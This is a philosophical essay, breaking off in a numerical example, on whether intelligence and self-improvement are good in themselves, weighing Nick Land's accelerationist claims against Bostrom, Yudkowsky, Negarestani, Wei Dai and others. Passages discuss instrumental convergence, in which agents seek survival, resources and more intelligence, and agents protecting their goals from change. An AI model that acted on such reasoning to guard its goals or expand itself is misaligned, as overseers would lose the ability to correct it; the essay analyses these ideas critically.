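# Is more intelligence good in itself? The "dumb in the direction of intelligence" distinction

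## The difference between being intelligent and moving towards intelligence

Intelligence is the capacity to solve problems and reach goals in many kinds of situations. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether it is good in itself or good only for what people do with it. A narrower question is whether becoming more intelligent is good in itself, even for a mind that starts with very little intelligence and never gains much.

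A statistics student needs a month for a chapter that classmates finish in an evening. The student does every exercise, gets most of them wrong, works out why, and by the end of the month can do a few things that were impossible for them at the start. A surgeon, by contrast, has a superb memory and a quick mind, and has built a career on one operation. Trials have begun to suggest that the operation does not help patients. The surgeon does not read them, changes the subject when younger colleagues bring them up, and gives a clever reply to anyone who persists.

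Almost anyone would call the surgeon more intelligent than the student. That answer concerns level, which is how intelligent something is now, rather than direction, which is whether it is becoming more or less intelligent. The student's level is low but rising, while the surgeon's is high but, on the subject that matters most to the patients, staying the same at best.

| | Moving towards more intelligence | Standing still or moving away |
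|---|---|---|
| High level now | A physicist who spends years trying to break their own best theory | The surgeon who will not read the trials |
| Low level now | The student with the month-long chapter | A sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain |

"Dumb in the direction of intelligence" is a label for the student's cell. The British philosopher Nick Land has this cell in mind when he claims that any struggle towards more intelligence is good.

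The sea squirt example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests its cerebral ganglion, which it now needs less. Bostrom doesn't treat this as a mistake, because thinking takes time and effort, and an agent with little need of it may do better with less.

Institutions also fit the table. A ministry that publishes its failures and changes course is moving towards intelligence, while one that sacks its statisticians is moving away from it, even if the remaining staff are clever.

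"Direction" could refer to the effort to understand or to the gain in intelligence. The student tries to understand and succeeds a little, but someone else might try as hard and learn nothing, and a small child grows cleverer without trying. An argument for the value of the effort is therefore not yet an argument for the value of the gain, or vice versa.

Level and direction don't determine what ends intelligence serves. The table would be the same if the student wanted to learn statistics to fake clinical results more convincingly and the surgeon gave half of every pay cheque to a children's hospital. Ends are a separate question, and they matter more to most people than level or direction.

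### Two technical versions of intelligence

Defining intelligence as problem-solving capacity deliberately leaves out good aims. Bostrom describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and distinguishes it from rationality, which some philosophers define more demandingly. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but observes that the man could still be a superb planner.

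Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and its risks, gives a more technical version in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He defines a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities, such as possible futures (planning) or possible designs (invention). For example, almost none of the ways to arrange a car's parts at random would produce something that rolls. For someone who wants to travel, a working car is therefore a tiny target, and a process that can reliably hit it is powerful. Yudkowsky measures this power in bits. If a fraction *p* of the possible arrangements are at least as good as the one reached, the process has done −log₂ *p* bits of work. Landing in the best 1/1,024 of the arrangements counts as 10 bits, and every halving of the target adds one more.

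For Yudkowsky, the target comes from preferences. He counts natural selection as a process of the same kind, with an implicit preference for efficient replicators. Hitting a vile target counts for as many bits as hitting a noble one of the same size.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes improving a process from improving what it produces, which makes moving towards intelligence harder than it looks. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it learned is lost when it dies. People pass on skills through speech and writing, and they invented science, but nobody has changed the basic design of the human brain. Yudkowsky knew of no training that could turn an arbitrary person into Albert Einstein. If movement requires improving the process itself, the student of statistics has gained some good tools but hardly moved. The student has still moved by the ordinary standard, which counts someone who can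 solve more problems than last month as more able. That standard seems more useful for people and institutions, while the stricter one is necessary for arguments about minds that redesign themselves.

Land's version starts from physics. Entropy is, roughly, disorder, and it does not fall in an isolated system. One part of the system can still become more orderly by pushing disorder into the rest, as a refrigerator does with heat. Land calls this local gain of order "extropy". In his account, intelligence produces extropy through feedback. A system acts, registers how well the action went, and corrects itself, which maintains an improbable state that would otherwise decay. Feedback distinguishes intelligence from order alone, since a snowflake is orderly but not intelligent. Feedback isn't enough to define intelligence, though, because a thermostat also corrects itself.

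Both men look for intelligence in improbable results, but they measure the improbability differently. Yudkowsky measures the car's improbability against somebody's wish to travel, so the wish and the skill remain separate. Land's definition mentions order but no wish, which makes it easier to think of intelligence as having its own purpose. Perhaps it makes this too easy, because feedback needs something to count as an error, and whatever determines what counts looks a lot like a goal.

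### What "dumb" can mean

"Dumb" is also ambiguous. In *A New Theory of Stupidity*, the philosopher Sacha Golob uses "dumbness" for low processing power, the kind of thing IQ tests measure, and "stupidity" for a lack of the right concepts. His example of stupidity is Douglas Haig, who commanded the British forces on the Western Front from December 1915. Sir Ian Hamilton, who led the Gallipoli campaign, supposedly remarked that Haig thought of the trenches as "mobile operations at the halt", meaning the cavalry war he had trained for, without the movement. Golob leaves it to historians to decide whether this was fair. If it was, Haig's problem was that he used a concept that defeated his own aims and had no better one, rather than that he thought slowly.

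By Golob's definition, a person or group is stupid with respect to a particular goal and a particular concept when using the concept undermines their pursuit of the goal, and they use it because they have no better concept or cannot readily access the one they have. The same general may therefore be stupid about trenches and shrewd about horses. Golob also judges stupidity by the person's own goal, so a murderer with a good set of concepts is not stupid.

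None of this fits the surgeon, who has plenty of processing power and knows what a clinical trial is. The political scientist David Rothkopf, whom Golob quotes, defined stupidity as "the wilful disregard of knowledge", which fits much better. Golob doubts this definition because a politician who ignores the facts on purpose, wins, and leaves others to deal with the damage seems more irresponsible than stupid. But it works well enough as a description of how a capable mind stops learning. The Austrian novelist Robert Musil made a related distinction between a "higher, pretentious form of stupidity" and ordinary dim-wittedness. He saw the higher form as a failure of intelligence in people who do not lack it, and thought it the more dangerous of the two.

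Kant reserved the word "stupidity" for a related failing, that of people who know the right rules but cannot tell which cases fall under them. An example is a learned physician who misapplies sound medicine. Kant thought no school could cure this. Golob also mentions the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who lost vast sums on increasingly ill-judged stock-market bets. His failing was foolishness, which has little to do with mathematical ability.

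Low capacity and poor concepts both limit how intelligent someone is now. Refusing to learn limits whether they become more intelligent, and people at any level can refuse. Someone who is "dumb in the direction of intelligence" therefore has low capacity, poor concepts, or both, but is willing to learn. The surgeon has high capacity and good concepts but is unwilling to learn. Poor concepts complicate the distinction because they can also keep a willing person from learning. On Hamilton's account, Haig could have studied every dispatch from the front and still interpreted each one in terms of cavalry.

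### Kinds of value

Whether any of this is good "in itself" depends on what the phrase means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains it with a chain of questions that starts with why it is good to help people in need. Helping them satisfies their needs, which is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure, and we can then ask what is good about pleasure. The answers must eventually end at something that is good without a further reason, and everything earlier in the chain gets its goodness from that.

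Philosophers long described this with a single contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value. Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this contrast conflates two distinctions. The first is between final and instrumental value, which depends on whether people value a thing for its own sake or as a means to something else. The second is between intrinsic and extrinsic value, which depends on whether a thing's goodness comes from its own nature or from an outside source.

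Final value and intrinsic value can differ, as in Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A museum may treasure that pen for its own sake and never write with it, yet an identical pen would not deserve the same care. The pen's value is final but not intrinsic, because it depends on history, which lies outside the pen. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) state the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic, which they find in Korsgaard, Kagan and John O'Neill. Other philosophers reject such examples and hold that intrinsic value is the basic notion.

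Rae Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two distinctions but revises them. Penicillin could cure infections for thousands of years before anybody knew it, so a thing can have instrumental value even when nobody values it as an instrument. A man who loves his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither as an end nor as a tool. Valuing a thing as an end also does not make it good, because people can be mistaken, like the miser who values money for its own sake when its worth lies in what it can buy.

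A thing has conditional value if it is valuable only when some condition holds. Kant's example is happiness. Everyone wants it for its own sake, but Kant held that it is good only if the person has a good will, so a wicked person's happiness has no value. Langton lists three ways to read the condition: happiness might help a person of good will do their duty, such a person might deserve happiness, or happiness might become good because such a person chooses it. Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that good people deserve happiness, while Korsgaard emphasizes choice.

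Intelligence might be good only as a means, like the miser's money, or only under certain conditions, as Kant thought happiness was, or it might be good in all circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces one of the most comprehensive lists of intrinsic goods, drawn up by the philosopher William Frankena. It includes truth, knowledge, understanding, wisdom, adventure and a good reputation, but does not name intelligence. This may be because knowledge and understanding are things a mind achieves, whereas problem-solving ability is a capacity for achieving them, and one can value the achievement without separately valuing the capacity.

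Moving towards intelligence could also be good either as a means or as an end. If the student's month of work is good only because it leads to an understanding of statistics, then a month that doesn't lead to that understanding is wasted. If the work is good as an end, the month is worth something even if the student never understands statistics.

Being good for somebody is also different from being good. Health is good for John even if he is a villain, but one might well deny that his health is a good thing. The same could be true of his intelligence.

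### Four claims about intelligence

People who praise intelligence often run together four claims:

- Intelligence is useful.
- Intelligence is a pro tanto good: it counts in favour of whatever has it, to some extent and in its own right, though other things can outweigh it.
- Intelligence outranks every other good.
- Intelligence brings good ends with it.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. Intelligence might be useful in the way a crowbar is, without making the world better merely by existing. Someone who prefers a clever world to a dull one, other things being equal, can still give up a little cleverness to prevent a great deal of pain, because they value intelligence but not above everything else. Someone could even rank intelligence above everything else and admit that very intelligent beings might be cruel. They would have to accept that cruelty for the sake of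 the intelligence, which is alarming but not contradictory.

The claim that intelligence brings good ends also doesn't support the claim that it is good in itself. If intelligence reliably made people kind, that would be an excellent reason to want more of it, but kindness might still be what mattered. The two claims also depend on different evidence. Whether intelligence brings good ends is a question about how minds work, and one brilliant, cruel person is enough to refute the claim that it always does. But no number of such people could show that intelligence has no value in itself, because something good is still good when other things outweigh it.

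Each of the four claims has a counterpart about moving towards intelligence, and these are just as easy to confuse. A person may think that learning makes a mind more likely to get what it wants but doubt that learning improves what it wants.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that a mind could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however clever or dim it was. If that is right, intelligence does not necessarily bring good goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence, because they help with almost any goal. If so, intelligence is useful to nearly every agent, and an agent's effort to get more of it is poor evidence of what the agent wants it for.

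## Nick Land's claim that any struggle towards more intelligence is good

Nick Land (born 1962) taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In Prospect's *Nick Land the alt writer*, a former doctoral student remembers him as a brilliant and rather immature supervisor who vanished around the turn of the century and ended up in Shanghai. Land is best known for accelerationism, roughly the view that people should let capitalism and technology speed up instead of restraining them. Monica Sobchak writes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint".

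Land's claim about intelligence comes from Xenosystems, a blog he began in 2013 as part of neoreaction, or the Dark Enlightenment. This movement rejects democracy and equality, and some of its members want to restore monarchy. Land belongs to its commercial wing. He wants states to compete like companies, and thinks being able to leave a bad state matters more than having the right to argue with it. He also accepts the label "Social Darwinist" and believes that everything valuable came out of a long, merciless culling of whatever failed. The blog is now offline, but many of its posts survive in two of his books, *Xenosystems Fragments* (2023) and *Xenosystems*, which its publisher advertises as the "ur-text of neoreactionary thought".

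These politics don't make an argument about intelligence valid or invalid. They do affect what Land is prepared to count as an improvement.

### The argument in "Intelligence and the Good"

The post is short, and its argument goes roughly like this:

1. From the standpoint of intelligence optimisation, which treats the increase of intelligence as the aim that guides everything else, more intelligence is better than less.
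2. Other standpoints are popular, and from them intelligence can look "problematic" and "scary". Land grants that there are risks but doesn't adopt those standpoints.
3. A mind that notices its own stupidity can become more accepting of its limits, or it can hunt for a way out.
4. The hunt is the better choice. "Even the dimmest, most confused struggle in the direction of intelligence optimization" is, Land writes, "immanently 'good' (self-improving)".
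5. If this were false, "we might as well all give up now".

In *Book review* (2024), jessicata, a blogger who once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, is inclined to agree with the conclusion. The conclusion is attractive, but the steps leading to it are much weaker.

From the standpoint of intelligence optimisation, more intelligence is better by definition, just as more wine is better from the standpoint of wine optimisation. Neither fact gives anyone a reason to adopt the standpoint. When Land rejects the alternatives, he states his allegiance without giving a reason for it, so the reason has to come from the rest of his argument.

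The choice between accepting stupidity and hunting for a way out leaves out most of what sensible people do. Someone who is bad at arithmetic can buy a calculator, and someone who will never understand contract law can find a good lawyer and spend the evenings learning Portuguese. Both have accepted a limit, and both may end up able to do more than if they had fought it. Still, Land has a real vice in mind. His main complaint about the universities and the press, which he and other neoreactionaries call "the Cathedral", is that they cannot learn. He says they react to a crisis by worrying about how it looks, and then try to persuade people that nothing is wrong. One can doubt that this describes universities and still recognise the vice in, for example, a surgeon who won't read clinical trials.

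The claim depends on what "immanently" means. Something is immanently good if it is good by a standard inside the activity rather than an outside one. On one reading, Land is saying that an attempt to become more intelligent is good *as an attempt to become more intelligent*. That is true, but in the same sense the clumsiest attempt to get rich is immanently good (enriching). On the other reading, he is saying that the attempt is good without qualification. That would be a substantial claim, but the first reading doesn't support it. The word "self-improving" makes the difference easy to miss because "improve" means "make better", and a burglar who practises on locks every night also improves, in the sense of becoming a better burglar.

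Land may have put "good" in quotation marks to concede this. If so, he has claimed very little, and it is hard to see why we should all give up if he is wrong.

A struggle to learn can also leave someone worse off. A man who realises that he knows nothing about investing might spend a year learning to predict share prices from the shapes of their charts. Before, if a friend had asked what the market would do, he would have said "I don't know". Now he gives a confident answer that is no better than a guess. His struggle was confused, and it was in the direction of intelligence in the sense that he wanted more intelligence. Land's sentence begins with effort ("struggle") and ends with gain ("self-improving"), but this man's effort left him worse at predicting his own success.

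The argument's final step appeals to what we need to believe. It would be depressing if the struggle were worthless, but that could still be true. We also wouldn't have to give up the struggle if it weren't good in itself. Even if learning were valuable only for its uses, a medical student would still have good reason to learn which drugs stop a heart attack.

A kinder interpretation focuses on the word "all". Compared with the minds that might exist, every human being is dim. If intelligence had value only at a high level, everyone's efforts would be worthless, including Einstein's as well as the statistics student's. This is a good reason to reject a very high threshold, but we can do that without placing the value in the movement towards more intelligence. Even a little understanding might be worth something, and more might be worth more, in which case the student's month matters because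 of what the student now understands.

Another charitable interpretation is that anyone who seriously wonders whether thinking is worthwhile has already started thinking. Land uses this point in a longer argument about what he calls the will-to-think. Here, it shows that people who ask the question value an answer, though they might value it only because they have a decision to make.

### Correcting errors about value

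Land could have made a better case by arguing that minds that can learn can correct their mistakes about value. Most societies in history have contained people who thought slavery was acceptable. Some of them changed their minds after hearing what slaves had to say or noticing that their own excuses contradicted one another. If they had been unable to learn, they would have kept the belief. We presumably hold some beliefs about value that are just as bad, and we don't know which, so we have a reason to want minds that can find out.

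The argument would be that a mind that can correct its errors can also correct its errors about value, so a mind that refuses to learn is stuck with the values it began with. This would explain why the direction of a mind's intelligence could matter more than its level. The surgeon may have better values than the student today, but any mistakes in the surgeon's values will probably remain.

In a related point, jessicata's review argues that values have to be worked out before they apply to much of the world. It makes no sense to ask what a rabbit would like us to do with the stars, because a rabbit cannot represent stars. Human values presumably have similar limits. Someone who has never thought past those limits has no value there, or only a vague one, so thinking further would not spoil a safe old value. Jessicata considers it obvious that values someone has thought about are better than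 unexamined ones.

This argument is much stronger than an appeal to not giving up, but it makes learning good only as a means. It also works only if people can be mistaken about value. If they can't, a mind that revises its values changes them without getting closer to being right.

An interrogator with no talent for the work might join a secret police force. The first prisoners say whatever will make the pain stop, and the names they give are useless. The interrogator isn't clever, but keeps records, compares each confession with what the police find later, drops methods that fail, and asks more experienced colleagues for advice. After five years, the interrogator gets accurate names from almost everyone.

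By Land's wording, every month of the interrogator's learning was "good", because it began in confusion and was self-improving. Error correction worked throughout, but it caught only errors about means. When a false name showed up in the records as a failure, the interrogator responded. The prisoners' suffering never showed up as a failure, because it wasn't one by the standards of the job or the interrogator. A lazy colleague learned nothing in five years and got few useful names, so the police arrested fewer people. If we had to choose one of them to be willing to learn, we would not choose the interrogator.

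Land's defenders might reply that the interrogator has learned one trade without becoming more intelligent in general, and that a mind that improved in general would eventually examine what it was doing. Land holds a similar view of very advanced minds, and argues in a post called "Stupid Monsters" that they must examine their own goals. But he made his claim about the "dimmest, most confused" struggle. Even a mind that examines a goal may keep it, as the interrogator could think honestly about cruelty and still continue because it pays well.

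They might instead say that the interrogator's learning was a pro tanto good, but that the suffering outweighed it. This is consistent, but the error-correction argument can't support it. According to that argument, learning is good because it tends to fix bad values, and here it fixed none and made the interrogator better at serving them. They would need another argument to show that the learning had some small worth of its own.

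A weaker version of Land's claim seems right. Other things being equal, a mind that keeps learning is more likely to improve its values than one that doesn't. How much more likely depends on what the mind treats as an error, and therefore on whether anyone can tell it that it is wrong about its aims and have it consider the objection.

### When the tool becomes the purpose

Land has a different argument for his conclusion, which doesn't require intelligence to improve anyone's values. He argues that intelligence can stop being a tool and become the purpose. He calls this "means-ends reversal" and defends it in a 2013 post, "Monkey Business".

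Land was answering a fellow neoreactionary, Michael Anissimov, who had insisted that the economy must serve something beyond itself. Most people would agree with Anissimov without much thought. Suppose a family builds a mill to make flour for the village. The mill makes money, which pays for a second mill, and a century later the firm owns forty. Its managers now judge each decision by whether it makes the firm grow, and would sell the mills if parking garages grew faster. Making flour, the firm's original purpose, is now just one of several ways for it to grow.

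Land thinks that in modernity, resources go into producing more resources, and what had been a means comes to control society. He is in favour of this. Because he thinks capitalism becomes more intelligent as it grows, he regards anyone who wants to make it a means again as an advocate of stupidity. He thinks the alternative is "monkey business", the contests over mates and status that evolutionary psychology would predict in apes.

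A miser who values money for its own sake has turned a means into an end, which philosophers usually treat as a mistake. In "Against Orthogonality", Land argues that nature has only ever produced final values this way, by letting instrumental values outgrow their original purposes. Curiosity may be an example. Exploring helped animals find food, and some of their human descendants now study distant galaxies, even though this doesn't help them find any.

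The blogger Malcolm Pollack objected to Land's view in 2017. His *Of Machines and Monkeys* starts from the traditional picture in which means form a hierarchy. We eat in order to live, and we want a productive economy because it reduces hunger and leaves people free for other things, but something has to be at the top. Pollack accepts that Land may be right about nature, and that altruism, justice, honour and love may be in us only because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread. But Land also says that looking for purposes outside nature is hopeless, and Pollack replies that Land cannot know this. Whole civilisations have organised themselves around such a purpose, and Pollack thinks it would have to be God.

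This part of the objection won't trouble anyone who shares Land's naturalism, since "you can't be certain" applies to nearly everything, but Pollack's other point should. If Land is right that the universe contains no purpose above us, then nothing above us commands us to maximise intelligence either. Pollack is free to pursue the health and happiness of human societies, mastery of himself, or love of his neighbour, and Land's own view leaves him no higher standard by which to call these choices wrong. Pollack concludes that he is "with the monkeys" whether or not naturalism is true.

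Pollack could have taken this further. If final values began as means to other ends, then friendship has the same origin as intelligence. It probably helped our ancestors survive, and people now want it even when it doesn't help. Land's account of where ends come from therefore gives him no reason to praise the desire for intelligence for its own sake and sneer at the same desire for love. The account also gives us no way to judge which of these desires to welcome, since some people's appetite for sugar began as a useful means too.

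A commenter on Pollack's post suggested that Land would reply that intelligence survives. On this view, minds and societies that put something else first will lose to those that put intelligence first, so even people who care about other things should favour it. This may be sound advice, but it would make intelligence valuable as a means of survival rather than in itself.

### Negarestani's reply

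The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani has attacked this appeal to winning. According to Vincent Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence, then left that influence behind for a form of rationalism that draws on Hegel and the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. He set out this rationalism in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

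Negarestani still agrees with Land that direction is essential to intelligence. In a conversation with Negarestani at the book's launch, his editor Robin Mackay explained that, in Negarestani's view, intelligence cannot be separated from its tendency to upgrade itself, and would stop being intelligence if it stopped expanding. Negarestani disagrees with Land about what counts as an upgrade.

Most of the disagreement comes from how Negarestani uses the word "intelligence". He puts problem-solving at the bottom of a hierarchy and calls it "intelligent behaviour". It is common in nature, and algorithms can reproduce a lot of it. Above it he puts mind, the set of faculties that structure experience and make the world intelligible. At the top is intelligence proper, which uses those faculties to work out what to think and do, and can revise them. He develops this account through a thought experiment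 that starts with a simple automaton with sensors and adds whatever it would need to become intelligent in the full sense. One thing it needs is company, because he follows Hegel in holding that intelligence belongs to a community with a shared language and not to an individual.

According to Mackay, Negarestani understands the tendency to self-improvement through Plato's idea of the Good. Plato says in the *Republic* that the Good makes things knowable, as the sun makes them visible, and that it also makes justice and everything else worth having. If that is right, understanding more and becoming better are closely connected. A community that tries to understand what it is will also have to ask what it ought to become, and the answer may oblige it to change. The firm with forty mills gets bigger without anybody asking what it ought to become, so its growth would not count as an increase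 in intelligence.

Negarestani replied to Land in a December 2025 talk, published by Triple Ampersand as *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). His central charge is that Land replaces justification with selection. Even if self-improving minds will out-compete others, as Land predicts, it doesn't follow that they ought to win or that what they believe is true.

He adds that winners are poor evidence even of what a contest rewards, since a trait can spread without being selected *for* if it happens to accompany a useful one. Contests also differ, and people design many of them. Negarestani draws here on the Russian revolutionary and systems theorist Alexander Bogdanov, who held that selection works differently depending on how a system is organised and which units are taken to be competing. Two firms that would ruin each other under one set of rules may depend on each other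 under another. A market price reflects scarcity and who knows what, but also who was able to coerce whom. In "IQ Shredders", Land himself argues that successful cities use up the clever people they attract, which is awkward for his claim.

Negarestani says that Land offers contempt instead of an argument about means-ends reversal. Someone can want to govern optimisation without opposing it. For example, the miller who asks what the forty mills are for may be happy to have all forty.

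Negarestani is at his best when answering an argument from Land's essay on the will-to-think. Land calls pure superhuman intelligence "Pythia", after the priestess who spoke the oracles at Delphi. He argues that since whatever we consistently want leads through Pythia, Pythia is what we really want. Negarestani answers that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that oxygen is what he really wants. Economists have long known that a roundabout method of production, such as making a net before catching fish, can yield more than a direct one. But the net is still for catching fish, however long it takes to make. Negarestani's reply undermines means-ends reversal as much as it does Pythia, because a means can be necessary to every one of our ends without becoming an end itself.

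Negarestani mostly criticizes writings other than "Intelligence and the Good". In those writings, Land describes improvement as absolute but obscure, with commerce as the guide to it. Negarestani argues that if nobody can say what makes a change an improvement, nobody can defend it as one, and people can only obey. "Intelligence and the Good", a shorter post, has a clearer standard because it counts a change as an improvement if it makes a mind more intelligent. But the post gives no reason to think that meeting this standard is good, and Negarestani is right that Land tends to treat requests for such a reason as a symptom of weakness.

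As Negarestani presents it, Le's review defends Land on this point on the grounds that we should not expect human reasons to settle what superior minds will value, and that only time will tell. Negarestani replies that "only time will tell" is itself offered as a reason. Le still has a point, since human standards of good reasoning have changed a great deal, and a greater mind might find ours as limited as we find a child's. Negarestani can accept this because he wants the standards to be open to revision. He insists only that others be able to trace and challenge how they were revised.

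Negarestani also sees the problem of the diligent interrogator. He warns in the Triple Ampersand essay that a creature that can revise itself can produce better errors as easily as better truths. His example comes from Jack London's novel *The Sea-Wolf*. Its captain, Wolf Larsen, has taught himself philosophy and lectures his crew on survival while he brutalises them. Admirers of the ruthless intellectual like Wolf. But his brother, Death Larsen, can barely read and survives selection without any philosophy, through sabotage, bribery and what Negarestani calls "the plain competence of cruelty".

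Negarestani's remedy is to expose revisions to challenge from other people, through counterargument, repeated tests and institutions that can be shown wrong. The interrogator's five years lacked this kind of challenge. The interrogator could learn from facts about the prisoners but treated any objection they made as just another noise in the room, so the prisoners themselves could not correct the interrogator. Negarestani also holds that anyone who can give and respond to reasons has a claim to recognition and to freedom from domination, which would rule out the interrogator's job altogether.

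Much of the moral conclusion depends on that last principle, which doesn't obviously follow from the nature of intelligence. We could define intelligence to exclude the interrogator's growing skill, but that would only change what we call the skill, and the prisoners would be no safer. A police force could have its own journals and review boards, with interrogators who scrupulously answer one another's criticisms but never consult a prisoner. Negarestani can say that such a community has closed itself off from reasons it ought to hear. To explain why it ought to hear them, he needs the claim that the prisoners matter, and a dog could also suffer in that room, though it has no reasons to offer anyone.

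## A pill that raises intelligence and may change your values

Suppose someone offers Mohandas Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He doesn't want anyone to die, and he knows people would die if he took it, so he refuses. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used this example to explain why an intelligent agent would normally protect its goals from change, and Bostrom includes protecting one's goals among the things almost any agent would seek as a means to its ends. A contract killer would have the same kind of reason to refuse a pill that would make him gentle, so the reasoning doesn't depend on Gandhi's goodness.

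Land thinks the example is "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", because it gives Gandhi a fixed commitment and asks only how he should protect it. In "Will-to-Think", another Xenosystems post, he offers Gandhi a different pill, which would make him vastly more intelligent but might also change his values, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict the change, because only someone who had taken the pill could follow the thinking that led to it.

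The murder pill is easy to refuse because Gandhi knows what he would become, and because the pill would make him want to kill without giving him any reason to. Any change Land's pill made to his values would come through his own thinking, and might be an improvement. Gandhi might extend his non-violence to insects. He might also decide that a short war would save more lives than it took, or lose interest in people and study number theory.

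Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think. He contrasts it with David Hume's view that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions, meaning that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want but not what to want. Land prefers the Confucian ideal of self-cultivation, in which people work on their own characters, including their desires. jessicata, who reviewed Land's book, is inclined to take the pill.

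### Does refusing contradict itself?

"Is there anything we trust above intelligence", Land asks, as a guide to doing the right thing? He considers any answer except "no" to be "self-destructively contradictory". We can't agree to think about the question, he argues, without already having decided in favour of thinking. Applied to Gandhi, the argument goes like this:

1. Gandhi wants to know whether he should take the pill.
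2. To find out, he thinks about it.
3. He therefore trusts thinking to tell him what he should do.
4. The pill would make him better at thinking.
5. If he refuses, he distrusts the very thing that led him to refuse.

This would be a good reply to someone who had reasoned their way to the conclusion that reasoning is worthless, but Gandhi can refuse the pill without believing that. A gambler who has lost a lot of money might think it over at breakfast and ask the casino to bar them, because they trust their thinking at breakfast but not the thinking they will do at midnight next to a roulette wheel. Similarly, Gandhi trusts the thinking he is doing now, with the values he has now, but that doesn't commit him to trusting the thinking of whoever he would be after the pill.

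Land could object that the gambler thinks worse at midnight, whereas Gandhi would think better after the pill. Gandhi would be better at solving problems, but we don't know which problems he would want to solve. A defendant who values intelligence in lawyers would still rather take advice from an average lawyer of their own than from the cleverest lawyer in the city, if that lawyer worked for the prosecution. A good guide to what is right needs suitable aims as well as ability, and Land's question is only about ability.

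Using something to settle a question also doesn't commit us to getting more of it no matter what we give up for it. A man who uses a map to decide where to live doesn't contradict himself by refusing to sell his house for a better map. If Land's argument worked, Gandhi would also be wrong to refuse a pill that made him very slightly more intelligent and was almost certain to make him cruel. He would have to think to refuse that pill too, but refusing it would obviously be sensible.

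Land also calls refusal "historically" unsustainable. If some people choose to think and others don't, he asks, "Who's going to win?" The thinkers might, but whether selection favours minds that seek intelligence is a separate question. Jessicata expects thought to be an advantage in a conflict, but adds that people with a strong will-to-think may be slow to prepare for a fight because they want good evidence before they treat anyone as an enemy.

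Negarestani objects that winning doesn't show who is right. Losing still matters to Gandhi, since a defeated pacifist may be unable to protect anyone. The risk of defeat is therefore a reason to take the pill, but he can weigh it against the risk of becoming someone who no longer wants to protect people.

### More than two choices

Land calls the dilemma "Boolean", meaning that Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse it. In a LessWrong comment on jessicata's review, collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, Wei Dai objects that Gandhi has many other options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and pick the one least likely to damage his values. He could first study metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true, to better understand what preserving his values would involve. He could also study how philosophers reach correct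 conclusions, if they do, before applying their methods to himself.

If, as Land describes it, only the pill lets anyone think the change through, metaethics can't tell Gandhi where he would end up. But he doesn't need to know that to prefer a slower method. If he became a little more intelligent each year, he could stop when he disliked what was happening, and his friends could tell him if he was becoming callous. He could also wait to see what happened to the first hundred people who took the pill. He can still take it next year if he refuses it today, but once he takes it he may never want his old values back.

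In reply to Dai, jessicata granted that the pill is not very realistic and that Land is overconfident, but thought the example's more important implication was that thinking hard about ethics will change people's values in practice, with or without a pill. The philosopher Peter Singer, for instance, has reasoned his way to rejecting much of ordinary morality. If thinking always does this, Gandhi can't become wiser and keep all his values unchanged, and the slower method only spreads the change over more years.

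Dai doubts that thinking always changes a person's values. Some people study metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts for their values to match, and decide to keep them. Dai considers these people overconfident, but thinks they show that we don't know whether correct thinking about ethics has to change anyone's values.

Even if jessicata is right, the size of the risk still matters, just as it makes sense not to smoke even though everyone ages. How the values change matters too. Someone who gives up meat after reading Singer can usually say which argument persuaded them, and that argument probably started from something they already believed, such as that cruelty is wrong, so one of their old values supports the new one. Land's pill might change Gandhi in this way, or it might just leave him caring about something else. In either case, he would be clever enough afterwards to give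 an excellent justification for his new values.

But a slow method isn't automatically safe. Dai warns that it may be hard to amplify oneself safely, or to reflect safely for a long time. Small risks also add up. If Gandhi's values have a 95% chance of surviving each of ten steps, and the risks are independent, they have only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. After each step, the person deciding whether to continue may already be slightly different from the one who started.

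Gandhi might try to protect his values by swearing, before he takes the pill, never to kill. Dai criticised a similar idea, that people could commit themselves now to what they would do after AI had transformed the world. He compared such a commitment to one agent yelling at another to do something the other doesn't want to do. David Matolcsi, who wanted to make the commitment, replied that a child might vow to spend a hundred-millionth of any future fortune on action figures, and that a child who became rich would usually keep the vow.

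Matolcsi is probably right about the child, but the vow would cost a billionaire only ten dollars. Gandhi's vow could require a much greater sacrifice if he came to believe that a war was necessary. It would also restrain him only if he still valued keeping promises after taking the pill.

### An example with numbers

Suppose Gandhi scores each outcome by his present values. If he doesn't take the pill, the good he does would score 40. If he takes it, the good he does would score 90 if his values survive and 0 if they don't. When the probability of survival is *p*, the pill's expected score is 90*p*, which is more than 40 if *p* is greater than 40/90, or about 44%. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 × 90 = 63, so taking the pill is clearly better.

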